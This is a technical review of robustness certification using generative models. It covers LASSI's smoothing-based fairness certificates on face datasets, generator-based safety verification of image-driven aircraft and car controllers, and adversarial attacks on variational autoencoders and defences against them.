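Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the result can change. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a share $p$ of the votes. After a move of length $\delta$, its share is still at least

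$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $s$. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, because every step then carries as many noisy copies as possible across it. The winner keeps more than half the votes as long as $\delta < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so this is the certified radius. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a general network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples. LASSI uses 100,000 noisy copies and accepts a 0.001 chance that the bound is wrong.

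A representation is a point in space, so the noisy outputs cannot be combined by majority vote. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead uses the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. LASSI adds the noise to the single number $t$, which moves the code back and forth along the attribute vector.

Suppose a ball of radius $\rho$ around the centre $r$ contains more than half of the outputs, and would still do so if the noise were centred on any other face on the segment. The smallest ball containing half of that other face's outputs then has a radius of at most $\rho$. The first ball contains more than half of the other face's outputs and the second contains at least half, so the balls overlap and their centres are at most $2\rho$ apart. Finding the smallest ball is hard in general, so Kumar and Goldstein instead use the sample with the smallest median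 distance to the others as the centre, which raises the bound to $3\rho$.

The formula for randomized smoothing also shows how large the ball has to be. LASSI uses noise of standard deviation 0.65, and the segment extends 1 in each direction. To still contain half of the outputs after a move of 1, a ball must initially contain a share of $\Phi(1/0.65)$, or about 94%. Allowing for sampling error raises this to around 96% of the 10,000 samples.

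Suppose that, for one face, a ball of radius 0.4 around $r$ contains the required 96% of the outputs, so $d_{cs} = 3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. Suppose also that the classifier's noise has standard deviation 2.5 and that "smiling" provably gets at least 88% of the votes at $r$. The face gets a certificate because the radius $d_{rs} = 2.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.88) = 2.9$ is more than 1.2. If "smiling" had only 65% of the votes, $d_{rs}$ would be 0.96 and the face would get no certificate, although the classifier's answer might still be constant.

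A certificate can be false only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. Center smoothing fails with probability at most 0.01 and randomized smoothing with probability at most 0.001, so the confidence is at least $1 - 0.01 - 0.001 = 98.9\%$, even if the two failures are related. The 98.9% figure applies to each face separately, so a batch of 312 certificates could contain three or four false ones on average.

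### Results on CelebA

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 CelebA test photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. The comparison network, labelled "plain" in the table, has the same structure but no penalty on the spread of the segment. The last two columns give the share of photographs for which both ends of the segment got the same answer as the original face. All figures are percentages for the smiling task, averaged over five training runs.

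| Attribute varied | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, plain | Certified, LASSI | Ends agree, plain | Ends agree, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3 | 85.9 | 0.6 | 98.0 | 78.4 | 99.6 |
| Young | 86.3 | 86.3 | 38.2 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Blond hair | 86.3 | 86.4 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 99.2 |
| Heavy makeup | 86.3 | 85.6 | 0.4 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 97.9 |
| Pale, young | 86.0 | 85.8 | 0.4 | 97.3 | 78.0 | 99.4 |
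| Pale, young, blond | 86.2 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 96.9 |

The jump from 0.6% to 98.0% may make the plain network look much less fair than it is. The certified share is a lower bound on how many faces get a constant answer, and the share whose two ends get the same answer is an upper bound. For pale skin, the plain network's true figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 78.4%, so LASSI's actual improvement may be as small as 20 percentage points, and for age it may be under four.

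The bounds for the plain network were too loose to be informative. Each of the 512 numbers in a representation has a variance of about 1, so the representations of two unrelated faces are typically $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$ apart. The average $d_{cs}$ for the plain network and pale skin was 33 on the validation photographs, which cannot rule out that changing the skin tone moves the representation as far as switching to an unrelated face would. LASSI's training made the network easier to certify as well as more consistent.

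Adding ten generated faces from each segment to the training data, with no penalty, raised the certified share for pale skin to only 12.2%. After this training, the classifier gave the same prediction at both ends of the segment for 90.1% of photographs.

LASSI lost little accuracy relative to the plain network, but both take Glow's codes as input. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier trained directly on the photographs reached 90.9% accuracy on the same test set, five points more than LASSI.

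In a second task, detecting earrings, LASSI certified 96% to 99% of photographs with an accuracy of 82% to 85%. But a classifier that always gave the more common answer would be right 78% of the time and perfectly consistent.

### Larger images, new tasks and FairFace

On 128-by-128 photographs, accuracy rose to about 90%, but the certified share for pale skin fell from 98.0% to 70.6% and varied widely between training runs. The share for age stayed at 97.2%. Peychev and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the smaller images, so tuning might recover some of the loss.

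They also trained representations without labels, replacing the classification reward with a reward for reconstructing Glow's code. A consumer could then use the same representation for tasks the producer had not anticipated. Across seven tasks, including detecting lipstick, wavy hair and an open mouth, LASSI certified 87% to 96% of photographs when one attribute varied and 80% to 87% when three did.

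FairFace is a collection of face photographs with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. The sensitive attribute was whether the dataset labels the person as Black, and the task was to predict age.

| Age groups | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, plain | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 5.7% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| 9 | 42.2% | 41.5% | 0.0% | 65.9% |

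These segments allow $|t| \le 0.5$ instead of 1. A full step along $a$ goes from one group's average code to the other's, so the FairFace certificates cover only half that distance.

### The pipeline that gets the certificate

As with any smoothing method, the certificate covers only the smoothed pipeline, so a developer who runs $R$ once without noise to save time loses the guarantee. Computing the smoothed representation takes thousands of samples, and evaluating one photograph took up to six seconds.

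A pipeline that adds noise along the skin-tone vector has no guarantee for age, and adding noise along the age vector makes it a different pipeline. At the end of the segment, half of the noisy codes fall outside it, so the pipeline's output there depends partly on faces that the regulator did not count as similar.

In the two-answer tasks, however, the final classifier is linear, and Cohen and colleagues show that randomized smoothing leaves a linear classifier's answers unchanged. They also show that the exact radius is the distance from $r$ to the decision boundary. Calculating that distance directly would avoid the 100,000 samples and the 0.001 chance of error.

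### Who counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the metric, and wanted it to be public and open to discussion. LASSI's metric consists of a trained generator, a vector of 12,288 numbers and a step size. The public could discuss the faces the generator produces, but could hardly discuss the vector.

The certified share depends heavily on the choice of vector. With makeup as the sensitive attribute, the share for the plain network was 0.4% using the difference of average codes, 11.5% using the normal of a linear classifier, and 92.8% using a vector corrected for correlations between makeup and smiling. Plain training does not involve the vector, so the network was no fairer in the last case. The corrected vector may also be shorter, which would explain part of the difference. With the corrected vectors, LASSI's advantage over the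 better of its two competitors was at most 9.7 points.

If the makeup vector also adds a smile, a smile detector should change its answer along the segment. LASSI trains the detector to keep the same answer, which helps it pass certification by ignoring a real smile.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested LASSI on faces that Glow did not generate. They used a text-guided diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA test photographs. Five people then checked the results against a list of features such as jawline and facial hair, and accepted 230 of 720 images. When detecting blond hair, an ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.26% of the edited faces and a LASSI model on 9.69%, a difference of about one image. LASSI was also less accurate, at 91.1% compared with 95.5%.

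This result is discouraging, but it comes from a single attribute that Peychev and colleagues had deliberately avoided. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so Glow's vector for sex probably changes hair colour too. Still, the test suggests that consistency along one generator's segment may do little to ensure consistency when another generator makes the same change.

### Certificates since LASSI

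Recent work on certifying individual fairness has mostly dealt with data in which the sensitive attribute is an explicit input. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses mixed-integer programming either to prove that changing the sensitive attributes cannot change the outcome, or to find a person for whom it does. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a provably fair network and randomises the sensitive attributes during training, so that training cannot introduce bias. Neither method needs a generator, because race or gender is an input value that can be changed directly. *CAD-VAE* (2025) does generate altered faces, such as a smiling man from a smiling woman, but uses them to improve fairness empirically, not to prove it.

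Niazi and colleagues may offer a way to certify changes to faces without a generator. For each photograph, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in the training data and add noise only in the directions in which those neighbours vary. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, their smile detector gave certified correct answers for 92% of 100 CelebA photographs, compared with 45% for ordinary randomized smoothing.

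That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the same $\sigma$ means at most half as much noise per pixel. The method's noise is $\sigma$ times the variation among the neighbours, and pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.5. The certified images are the original photograph plus a weighted mixture of others, so they look like double exposures, which generative models were meant to avoid. The directions also do not separate skin tone from pose or lighting, so the result is not yet a fairness certificate.

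### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher argues that fairness cannot be defined as similar treatment. In one of his counterexamples, a college admissions system treats similar applicants alike by rejecting everybody, yet a capable applicant could rightly call the rejection unfair. In another, a system raises everyone's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for no reason. Dwork and colleagues had noted that giving everyone the same outcome always satisfies their condition, and they relied on a separate measure of usefulness to exclude it. This measure excludes a useless classifier, but not one that is useful to its owner and harsh to everyone it classifies.

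His other main objection is that measuring similarity requires first deciding which differences matter, and this is already a judgment about fairness. He compares two universities. One favours white applicants because a racist environment makes them more likely to succeed, and the other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test. Both take race into account, and either could count as individually fair under a suitable metric, so choosing the metric requires a moral judgment that the metric itself can't provide.

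LASSI makes that judgment in advance by requiring the same answer for every value of the sensitive attribute. Fleisher criticises an earlier method because such a rule would also forbid the second university's correction. This matters a great deal for admissions or hiring, though little for detecting smiles.

Individual fairness also does not remove differences between groups. Jung and colleagues measured the largest gap between men and women in how often people with the same true hair colour received a given answer. It was 47.1 percentage points for the ordinary classifier. Training the network to give a face and its edited copy the same output cut the share of changed answers to 2.53%, but increased the gap to 51.0 points. They attribute the increase to the network no longer using features such as beards and relying more on hair length, which differs between the groups but need not change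 when a person's sex does. LASSI reduced the gap to 31.8 points while barely changing how consistent the answers were, so neither kind of fairness reliably predicted the other.

Certificates also exist for group fairness. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, train representations that limit the difference in positive predictions between groups for any classifier built on them. The user chooses the limit and the confidence, and the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" if it cannot meet them. The guarantee assumes access to the classifier that would produce the largest difference, which the researchers approximate by training one. It also permits a classifier to treat two nearly identical people differently, as long as the difference between groups stays within the limit.

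Fleisher recommends using individual fairness alongside other tests, partly because group statistics can reveal a bias in the similarity metric itself. LASSI's metric could have such a bias because people decided which CelebA faces to label "young" or "pale". If they shared a bias, averaging thousands of their labels would carry it into the attribute vector.

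## Can a generator stand in for a camera when a controller is verified?

A generator can take the camera's place in a safety proof, and researchers have completed such proofs for small steering and braking systems. These proofs cover only generated pictures. Measurements on real pictures can extend them to the camera, but the extended result holds only with a stated probability and under conditions like those in the measurements.

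A controller is harder to certify than a classifier because its outputs change its later inputs. When a network steers an aircraft by camera, each steering angle affects where the aircraft goes, and the next picture shows the runway from the new position. A steering error that is harmless once can push the aircraft off the runway if it recurs for several seconds. The safety requirement also applies to the aircraft's position rather than to the pictures, so the proof needs a model of what the camera shows in each physical state.

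In simple scenes, geometry can provide a formula that relates the system's state to the camera image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses this approach for controllers that act on colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. No such formula exists for a runway with worn markings and changing light, but a conditional generator $G$ can learn this relationship from examples. It takes the state $s$ and a few latent variables $z$ as inputs, and connecting its output to the controller $C$ gives a single network, $C(G(s, z))$.

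### The taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of the distance $p$ from the centre line and the heading error $\theta$. A network estimates both from a wing camera's picture, and the steering angle is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta,$$

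where $\hat p$ is the estimate of $p$ in metres and $\hat\theta$ the estimate of $\theta$ in degrees.

Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN on 10,000 pictures of a 200-metre stretch of runway, taken from the flight simulator X-Plane and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The GAN had two latent variables, which were meant to capture differences such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. Most verifiers at the time worked only on fully connected ReLU networks, so the team trained one with four hidden layers of 256 units to copy the GAN's output. Training this smaller network directly as a GAN worked badly, because it seemed to produce only views from between the dashes.

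The proof works on small cells of states:

1. Divide the states into 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, use bound propagation with splitting to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all its states and all latent codes.
3. Put these angles into the equations of motion, which gives a box containing every possible next state.
4. Record every cell that the box touches as a possible successor.

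A cell is safe if no chain of successors from it leads off the runway. Repeatedly moving from a set of cells to their successors gives the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in at each time.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre within 16 seconds. It then stopped changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

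These results exclude part of the generator's output. Images from the edge of the latent space often contained artefacts, so Katz and colleagues cut each latent variable's range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of that space.

Katz and colleagues compared generated pictures with the simulator's by computing the distance from each training picture to the closest one the generator can make for the same state. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. The share of training pictures within a chosen distance measures how much of the data the generator reproduces, and it was clearly higher for the copied network than for the one trained directly. But no particular distance guarantees that the proof carries over, because a small change in the wrong pixels could still alter the steering. They also found that the controller's estimates and the simulated paths looked similar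 with both kinds of picture. This evidence is more relevant, though it comes from samples.

### Keeping the reachable set small

The bounds in step 3 lose the connection between state and steering. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line with a heading error $\theta$ between 0 and 1 degree, the estimates are perfect, and the controller holds its steering angle $\phi$ for one second. At this speed and wheelbase, the heading changes by about $\phi$ degrees per second, so the new error is $\theta - 0.44\,\theta = 0.56\,\theta$, which is between 0 and 0.56 degrees. Step 3 combines any heading error from 0 to 1 degree with any steering angle from −0.44 to 0 degrees. The resulting range, −0.44 to 1 degree, is wider than the initial one even though the controller nearly halves the error.

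Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this by including the equations of motion in the analysis of the network, so that each steering angle stays tied to the states that produce it. They also "unroll" the loop, joining several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one larger network, so the verifier rounds the result up to whole cells only once every few steps. In the taxiing problem, the final region contained 661 cells with the original method, 383 when they included the equations of motion, and 240 when they also unrolled two steps. Unrolling raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

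Rounding matters even more in their second problem, a car braking for a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance (up to 60 metres) and the speed (up to 30 metres per second), divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A GAN generates 32-by-32 pictures from the distance and four latent variables. At 20 control decisions per second, a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers at most 1.5 centimetres between decisions. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, so rounding can bring the car a whole cell closer at every decision. Working one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe, even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres away. They proved 2,669 cells safe by unrolling three steps.

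Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since settled every cell for the same GAN and controller:

| Method and generator | Decisions per second | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey GAN | 20 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| the same | 10 | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 |
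| the same | 5 | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey GAN | 20 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| the same, colour world model | 20 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

With a slower controller, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but far fewer cells remained undecided because there were fewer rounding steps. The undecided cells in the first row were therefore mostly due to a weakness of the method, as the results in the fourth row confirm.

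Akinwande and colleagues made most of the progress by also working backwards. They compute the reachable set up to some moment, calculate the set of states from which a collision is still possible, and show that the two sets do not overlap. This method proved 3,774 of the safe cells safe, compared with three for unrolling. The whole calculation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

The high number of failures is weak evidence against the controller. With the published braking constants, full braking slows the car by 7.9 metres per second each second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. By this calculation, no controller could prevent a crash in about 32% of the grid.

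### What should the latent variables represent?

The proofs for the grey GAN cover very little variation in the pictures. Cai and colleagues trained it with four standard normal latent variables but let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01 in the proofs. All four fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proofs probably cover little more than one picture for each distance.

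Akinwande and colleagues instead use a latent variable with a physical meaning, the height of the sun. For the colour version of the braking problem, they trained a small decoder, which they call a stochastic world model, on pictures from the driving simulator CARLA. The decoder takes the state and the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees, as inputs. A certificate then covers every sun height in that range, even if the height changes abruptly from one picture to the next. It does not cover rain or a differently painted car, because the decoder has no inputs for them.

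The decoder, with 28,591 parameters, reproduced held-out pictures better than a GAN with 3.86 million, scoring 0.82 against 0.49 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison favours the decoder, which received each picture's true sun height and had trained on drives from the same simulation. The GAN's training data are unpublished, and its latent variables stayed at zero. Of the 1,825 undecided cells in the table, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. The result also depends on using a simpler network to estimate distance, because the original uses attention layers, for which good bounds are hard to compute.

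Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*, remove the latent variables, so their decoder makes exactly one picture for each state. They argue that latent variables without physical meaning force the verifier to cover pictures the camera would never take. Removing them makes the proof easier, but any variation in the camera's pictures then counts as decoder error, which has to be measured separately.

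### A statistical bound on the gap

Conformal prediction uses a set of measured errors to compute a bound that will hold for the next error with a chosen probability. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors' distribution. This method could be applied to the taxiing aircraft.

Suppose the aircraft taxis 99 times from randomly chosen starting states, in runs not used to train the generator. At every step, we give the controller both the real picture and the generated picture for the same state, and record the difference between the two steering angles. We keep only the largest difference from each run, then sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.

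Now consider one more run under the same conditions. Its largest difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the 95th smallest of the original 99 with a probability of at most 5%. In general, with $k$ measurements and an accepted failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the measurement in place

$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $r = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$.

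Suppose the 95th smallest difference is 0.8 degrees. If the verifier has proved that the steering angle in some cell lies between −2.0 and −1.4 degrees, we widen the range to −2.8 to −0.6 degrees and compute the successors from that. Doing this in every cell enlarges the reachable set, which then contains the real aircraft throughout a new run with at least 95% probability.

Each measurement has to summarise a whole run, because a bound that holds for 95% of single pictures could fail somewhere in almost every run of 20. Bounding each picture separately, so that the 20 failure probabilities add up to at most 5%, would allow only 0.25% for each, and the formula would then require at least 399 measurements.

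Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of bound on control actions in *Bridging Dimensions*, without using a generator. They trained small networks to imitate an image-based controller directly from the state, and bounded the difference between the networks' actions and the controller's. They compared this with a bound on how far the two systems' trajectories drift apart, which enlarges the final set once instead of widening the action at every step. With 60 runs per region, the trajectory bound verified 79% of the truly safe cells for a pendulum, 72% for a car climbing a hill and 75% for a pole balanced on a cart, compared with 41%, 27% and 72% for the action bound. The action bound is more conservative because it allows for the largest error at every step, always in the worst direction.

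The 2025 paper applies the trajectory bound to generated pictures. For the balanced pole, the 95% bound was 1.472 with a GAN and 0.093 with the deterministic decoder. The pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright, or 0.209 radians, so enlarging the set by the GAN's bound makes a certificate impossible. The decoder's bound is still almost half of that limit. For the pendulum, the bounds were 0.358 and 0.049, and the limit was 0.15. Part of the improvement came from training the decoder so that the controller responds to a generated picture as it does to the real one.

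### What the bound assumes about future runs

The bound holds only if the next run is like the measured ones. If all 99 took place in dry weather, it does not cover a wet runway. Nor does it cover a new camera or a different distribution of starting states. Retraining the controller also requires new measurements, because it changes both how the controller responds to each picture and which states the aircraft visits. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) leaves the use of data from a different controller to future work.

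Even under the same conditions, the 95% is an average over starting states. If one run in twenty starts near the edge of the runway, the bound could fail on all of those runs and still meet the 95% figure. Geng and colleagues worded their 2023 theorem as if, with 95% probability, the enlarged set contained every run from the region. Conformal prediction supports the claim only for one randomly chosen run, which is how the 2025 theorem is worded. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of measurements, so with one particular set of 99 runs, the bound's true failure rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

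Separate error bounds for different regions of the state space show where the errors are large. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the errors of a state-estimation network in this way and uses the bounds to compute reachable sets over 50 steps. Combining the regions made the guarantee more conservative than the intended 95%.

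Higher confidence requires many more runs. With 99 measurements, the strictest possible bound is the largest measurement, which gives 99% confidence. A failure probability of one in a million would take at least 999,999 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a runway. The experiments described here also relied heavily on simulators for their "real" pictures: X-Plane for taxiing, CARLA for the colour braking problem, and OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated tasks, for the pendulum and the balanced pole. A bound measured this way covers the gap between the generator and the simulator, but not the gap between the simulator and a physical camera.

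## Can the variational autoencoder itself be attacked, and can it be certified?

Attackers can fool a VAE through its encoder, and researchers have certified only very small VAEs against such attacks. These attacks matter for latent-space certification because a certificate for a photograph $x$ covers a latent set placed around its code $E(x)$. If a change to the photograph too small to notice moves the code, the latent set moves with it.

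In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) distorted a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman so that a standard VAE reconstructed a face much like that of the magazine editor Anna Wintour. Suppose we proved that a classifier is constant on a segment that starts at the distorted photograph's latent code and follows an attribute vector for age. The proof would be correct, but it would cover pictures resembling Wintour at different ages, even though the photograph still shows Jackman.

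Such attacks pose little risk to a developer who certifies a fixed collection of trusted photographs. The risk arises when a deployed system encodes new images, as happens when AuditAI's users check whether a code lies in a certified range. A conditional VAE is less vulnerable because its decoder also receives the photograph, so moving the code changes only the fog or shear. A normalizing flow's code can also change sharply, but it still decodes to the image it came from.

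### Attacking the code or the reconstruction

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the latent attack. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$ and searches for a distortion $d$ of the original image $x$ that solves

$$\min_d \;\; \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x + d)\,\|\,q(z \mid x_t)\big) + C\,\|d\|,$$

with all pixels of $x + d$ kept in their valid range. Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the normal distribution that the encoder outputs for $x$, and the KL divergence measures how far the attacked image's distribution is from the target's. A large $C$ keeps the distortion small, and a small $C$ brings the code closer to the target's. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

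Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of $C$ on each of 25 pairs of images. They found VAEs much harder to fool than classifiers. Distortions large enough to fool a classifier barely changed the reconstructions, and moving a reconstruction closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. But some hand-picked values of $C$ gave an input that resembled the original and a reconstruction that resembled the target.

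They also tried to bring the reconstruction close to the target, but this only blurred the reconstruction. Later attacks on the reconstruction worked. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked a VAE and a VAE-GAN in three ways: through a classifier attached to the code, through the code itself, and through the reconstruction, using the VAE's training loss. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes these attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) minimised the pixel distance between the reconstruction and the target, plus the same penalty $C\|d\|$.

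Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a score for resistance to attack. For each $C$, they plotted the remaining distance to the target against the size of the distortion, and took the area under the curve. A score near 100 means the attack made almost no progress, even with distortions nearly large enough to turn the original into the target directly. The table gives averages over handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. DRAW is a VAE that builds its picture over several steps, looking at one patch at a time.

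| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 95 | 47 |

The 16-step DRAW looked almost immune until the attack targeted its reconstruction, so a high score against one attack is weak evidence of general robustness.

### What makes an encoder sensitive?

An attacker who only wants to wreck the reconstruction needs no target and hardly any search. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, compute the worst direction from the encoder's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of rates at which the mean code changes with each pixel. A small change $\eta$ moves the mean code by about $J\eta$, so the squared distance it moves is

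$$\|J\eta\|^2 = \eta^\top J^\top J\,\eta.$$

To first order, an input change of a given length moves the code most when it points along the eigenvector of $J^\top J$ with the largest eigenvalue. Suppose a two-pixel image has the code $4x_1 - 3x_2$. Then $J = (4, -3)$, and the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are 25 and 0. A change of length 0.1 in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ moves the code by 0.5, while a change of the same length in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ does not move it.

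Khan and Storkey add a matching term for the encoder's spread $\sigma$, which also depends on the image. One step along the worst direction spoiled reconstructions of digits, clothing and CelebA faces, while the inputs still looked the same. The direction is optimal only for very small steps, because $J$ changes with the image.

Sensitivity depends strongly on $\beta$, the training weight on the KL term, which pulls the codes towards the standard normal distribution. A VAE with $\beta$ different from 1 is called a β-VAE. Khan and Storkey trained 50 models on each of two datasets, with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 10. As $\beta$ rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and attacks needed longer steps to do the same damage.

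Willetts and colleagues explain that with almost no noise in the codes, a powerful encoder and decoder can behave like a lookup table, where neighbouring codes stand for unrelated images and the gaps between them have no particular meaning. Noise prevents this because the code for a face is then drawn at random from a neighbourhood, so everything in that neighbourhood has to decode to roughly that face.

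Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, prove that the best encoder distribution for a given decoder is

$$q(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,p(x \mid z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ weakens the influence of the image, so the distribution spreads out towards the prior $p(z)$. For example, suppose one latent coordinate has a standard normal prior and the image contributes a precision (one over the variance) of 99. At $\beta = 1$, the total precision is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. At $\beta = 10$, the total precision is 10.9 and the standard deviation is 0.30.

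A larger $\beta$ also makes the reconstruction blurrier. If $\beta$ is very large, the code contains almost no information about the image. An attacker then cannot move the code far, but it is also useless for representing a person's face at different ages.

### Defences and how they held up

Willetts and colleagues tried the β-TCVAE because it loses less reconstruction quality than a β-VAE. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) had designed it to encourage each latent coordinate to describe a separate property by penalising total correlation, the extent to which the coordinates depend on one another across the dataset. Willetts and colleagues then applied the penalty to a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables. The penalty did not help when only the lowest layer fed the decoder, probably because the attacker only had to control that layer. It helped once they fed every layer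 to the decoder, and they call this model the Seatbelt-VAE.

They measured the accuracy of a small classifier that reads the latent code, before and after a latent attack aimed at an image of another class:

| Model | House numbers, before | House numbers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

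The improvement is large, but later tests of the β-TCVAE were less favourable. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) attacked it without a target, changing each pixel by up to 0.2. They scored how similar the reconstructions of the original and attacked images were, with 1 meaning identical. The β-TCVAE did better than a plain VAE on MNIST (0.46 against 0.36) but worse on pictures of clothing (0.42 against 0.47).

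Kuzina and colleagues instead propose correcting the code at test time, without retraining the network. The attack makes the encoder produce the wrong code, but the decoder works as before. An attacked image of a seven still looks like a seven, so a code that decodes to a similar image should be close to the seven's original code. The method starts from the encoder's code and takes hundreds of random steps using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm that here favours codes that are likely under the prior and decode to something close to the input.

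The table shows the effect on plain VAEs. The accuracies are for a linear classifier that takes the latent code as input, and the attack on the classifier is separate from the attack on the encoder.

| Dataset | Correction | Similarity, attacked | Accuracy, not attacked | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 0.36 | 90% | 5% |
| MNIST | yes | 0.76 | 76% | 19% |
| Clothing | no | 0.47 | 78% | 1% |
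| Clothing | yes | 0.54 | 56% | 13% |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | no | 0.19 | 100% | 2% |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | yes | 0.90 | 42% | 11% |

The reconstructions recover well, at least for digits, but the classifier's accuracy mostly does not. On unattacked images, Kuzina and colleagues' method improved reconstruction error, but accuracy on coloured digits fell from 100% to 42%, although they say the method does not reduce performance on such images. The classifier was trained on the encoder's uncorrected mean codes, which may explain part of the drop.

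Cemgil and colleagues train smooth encoders to give an attacked image nearly the same code as the original. Kuzina and colleagues quote the method's results on coloured digits. An encoder trained for changes of up to 0.1 kept 89% accuracy at that size and 2% at 0.2, while one trained for 0.2 kept 87% at 0.2. These accuracies are much higher than those of the corrected codes, but the reported reconstruction errors were about five times those of an ordinary VAE. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the original evaluation and had contacted its authors, so it is hard to know how much the method worsens reconstruction.

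An attacker might also know about the correction and plan for it. Kuzina and colleagues found such attacks much harder to construct, but they tried only standard gradient ascent, and useful gradients are difficult to compute through a long chain of random steps. Several defences for classifiers looked strong for this reason until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Many current image generators run a diffusion model in the latent space of an autoencoder much like a VAE. They encode a photograph before editing it, so latent attacks apply to them too. Recent research on these encoders often uses such attacks to protect images from editing. A photographer adds a faint pattern to a photograph that changes its latent code, so an editing model starts from the wrong image. Other researchers try to remove these patterns by compressing or regenerating the image. Both the protection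 and removal methods are empirical, with no proof that they will keep working.

### What would a guarantee for a VAE say?

A classifier's certificate guarantees that its answer does not change. A VAE cannot have the same guarantee, because almost any change to the input alters the reconstruction slightly, and the random draw of the code makes the reconstruction vary even when the input stays the same. Camuto and colleagues therefore call a VAE $r$-robust to an input change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within distance $r$ of the original reconstruction, which they compute from the mean code, without noise.

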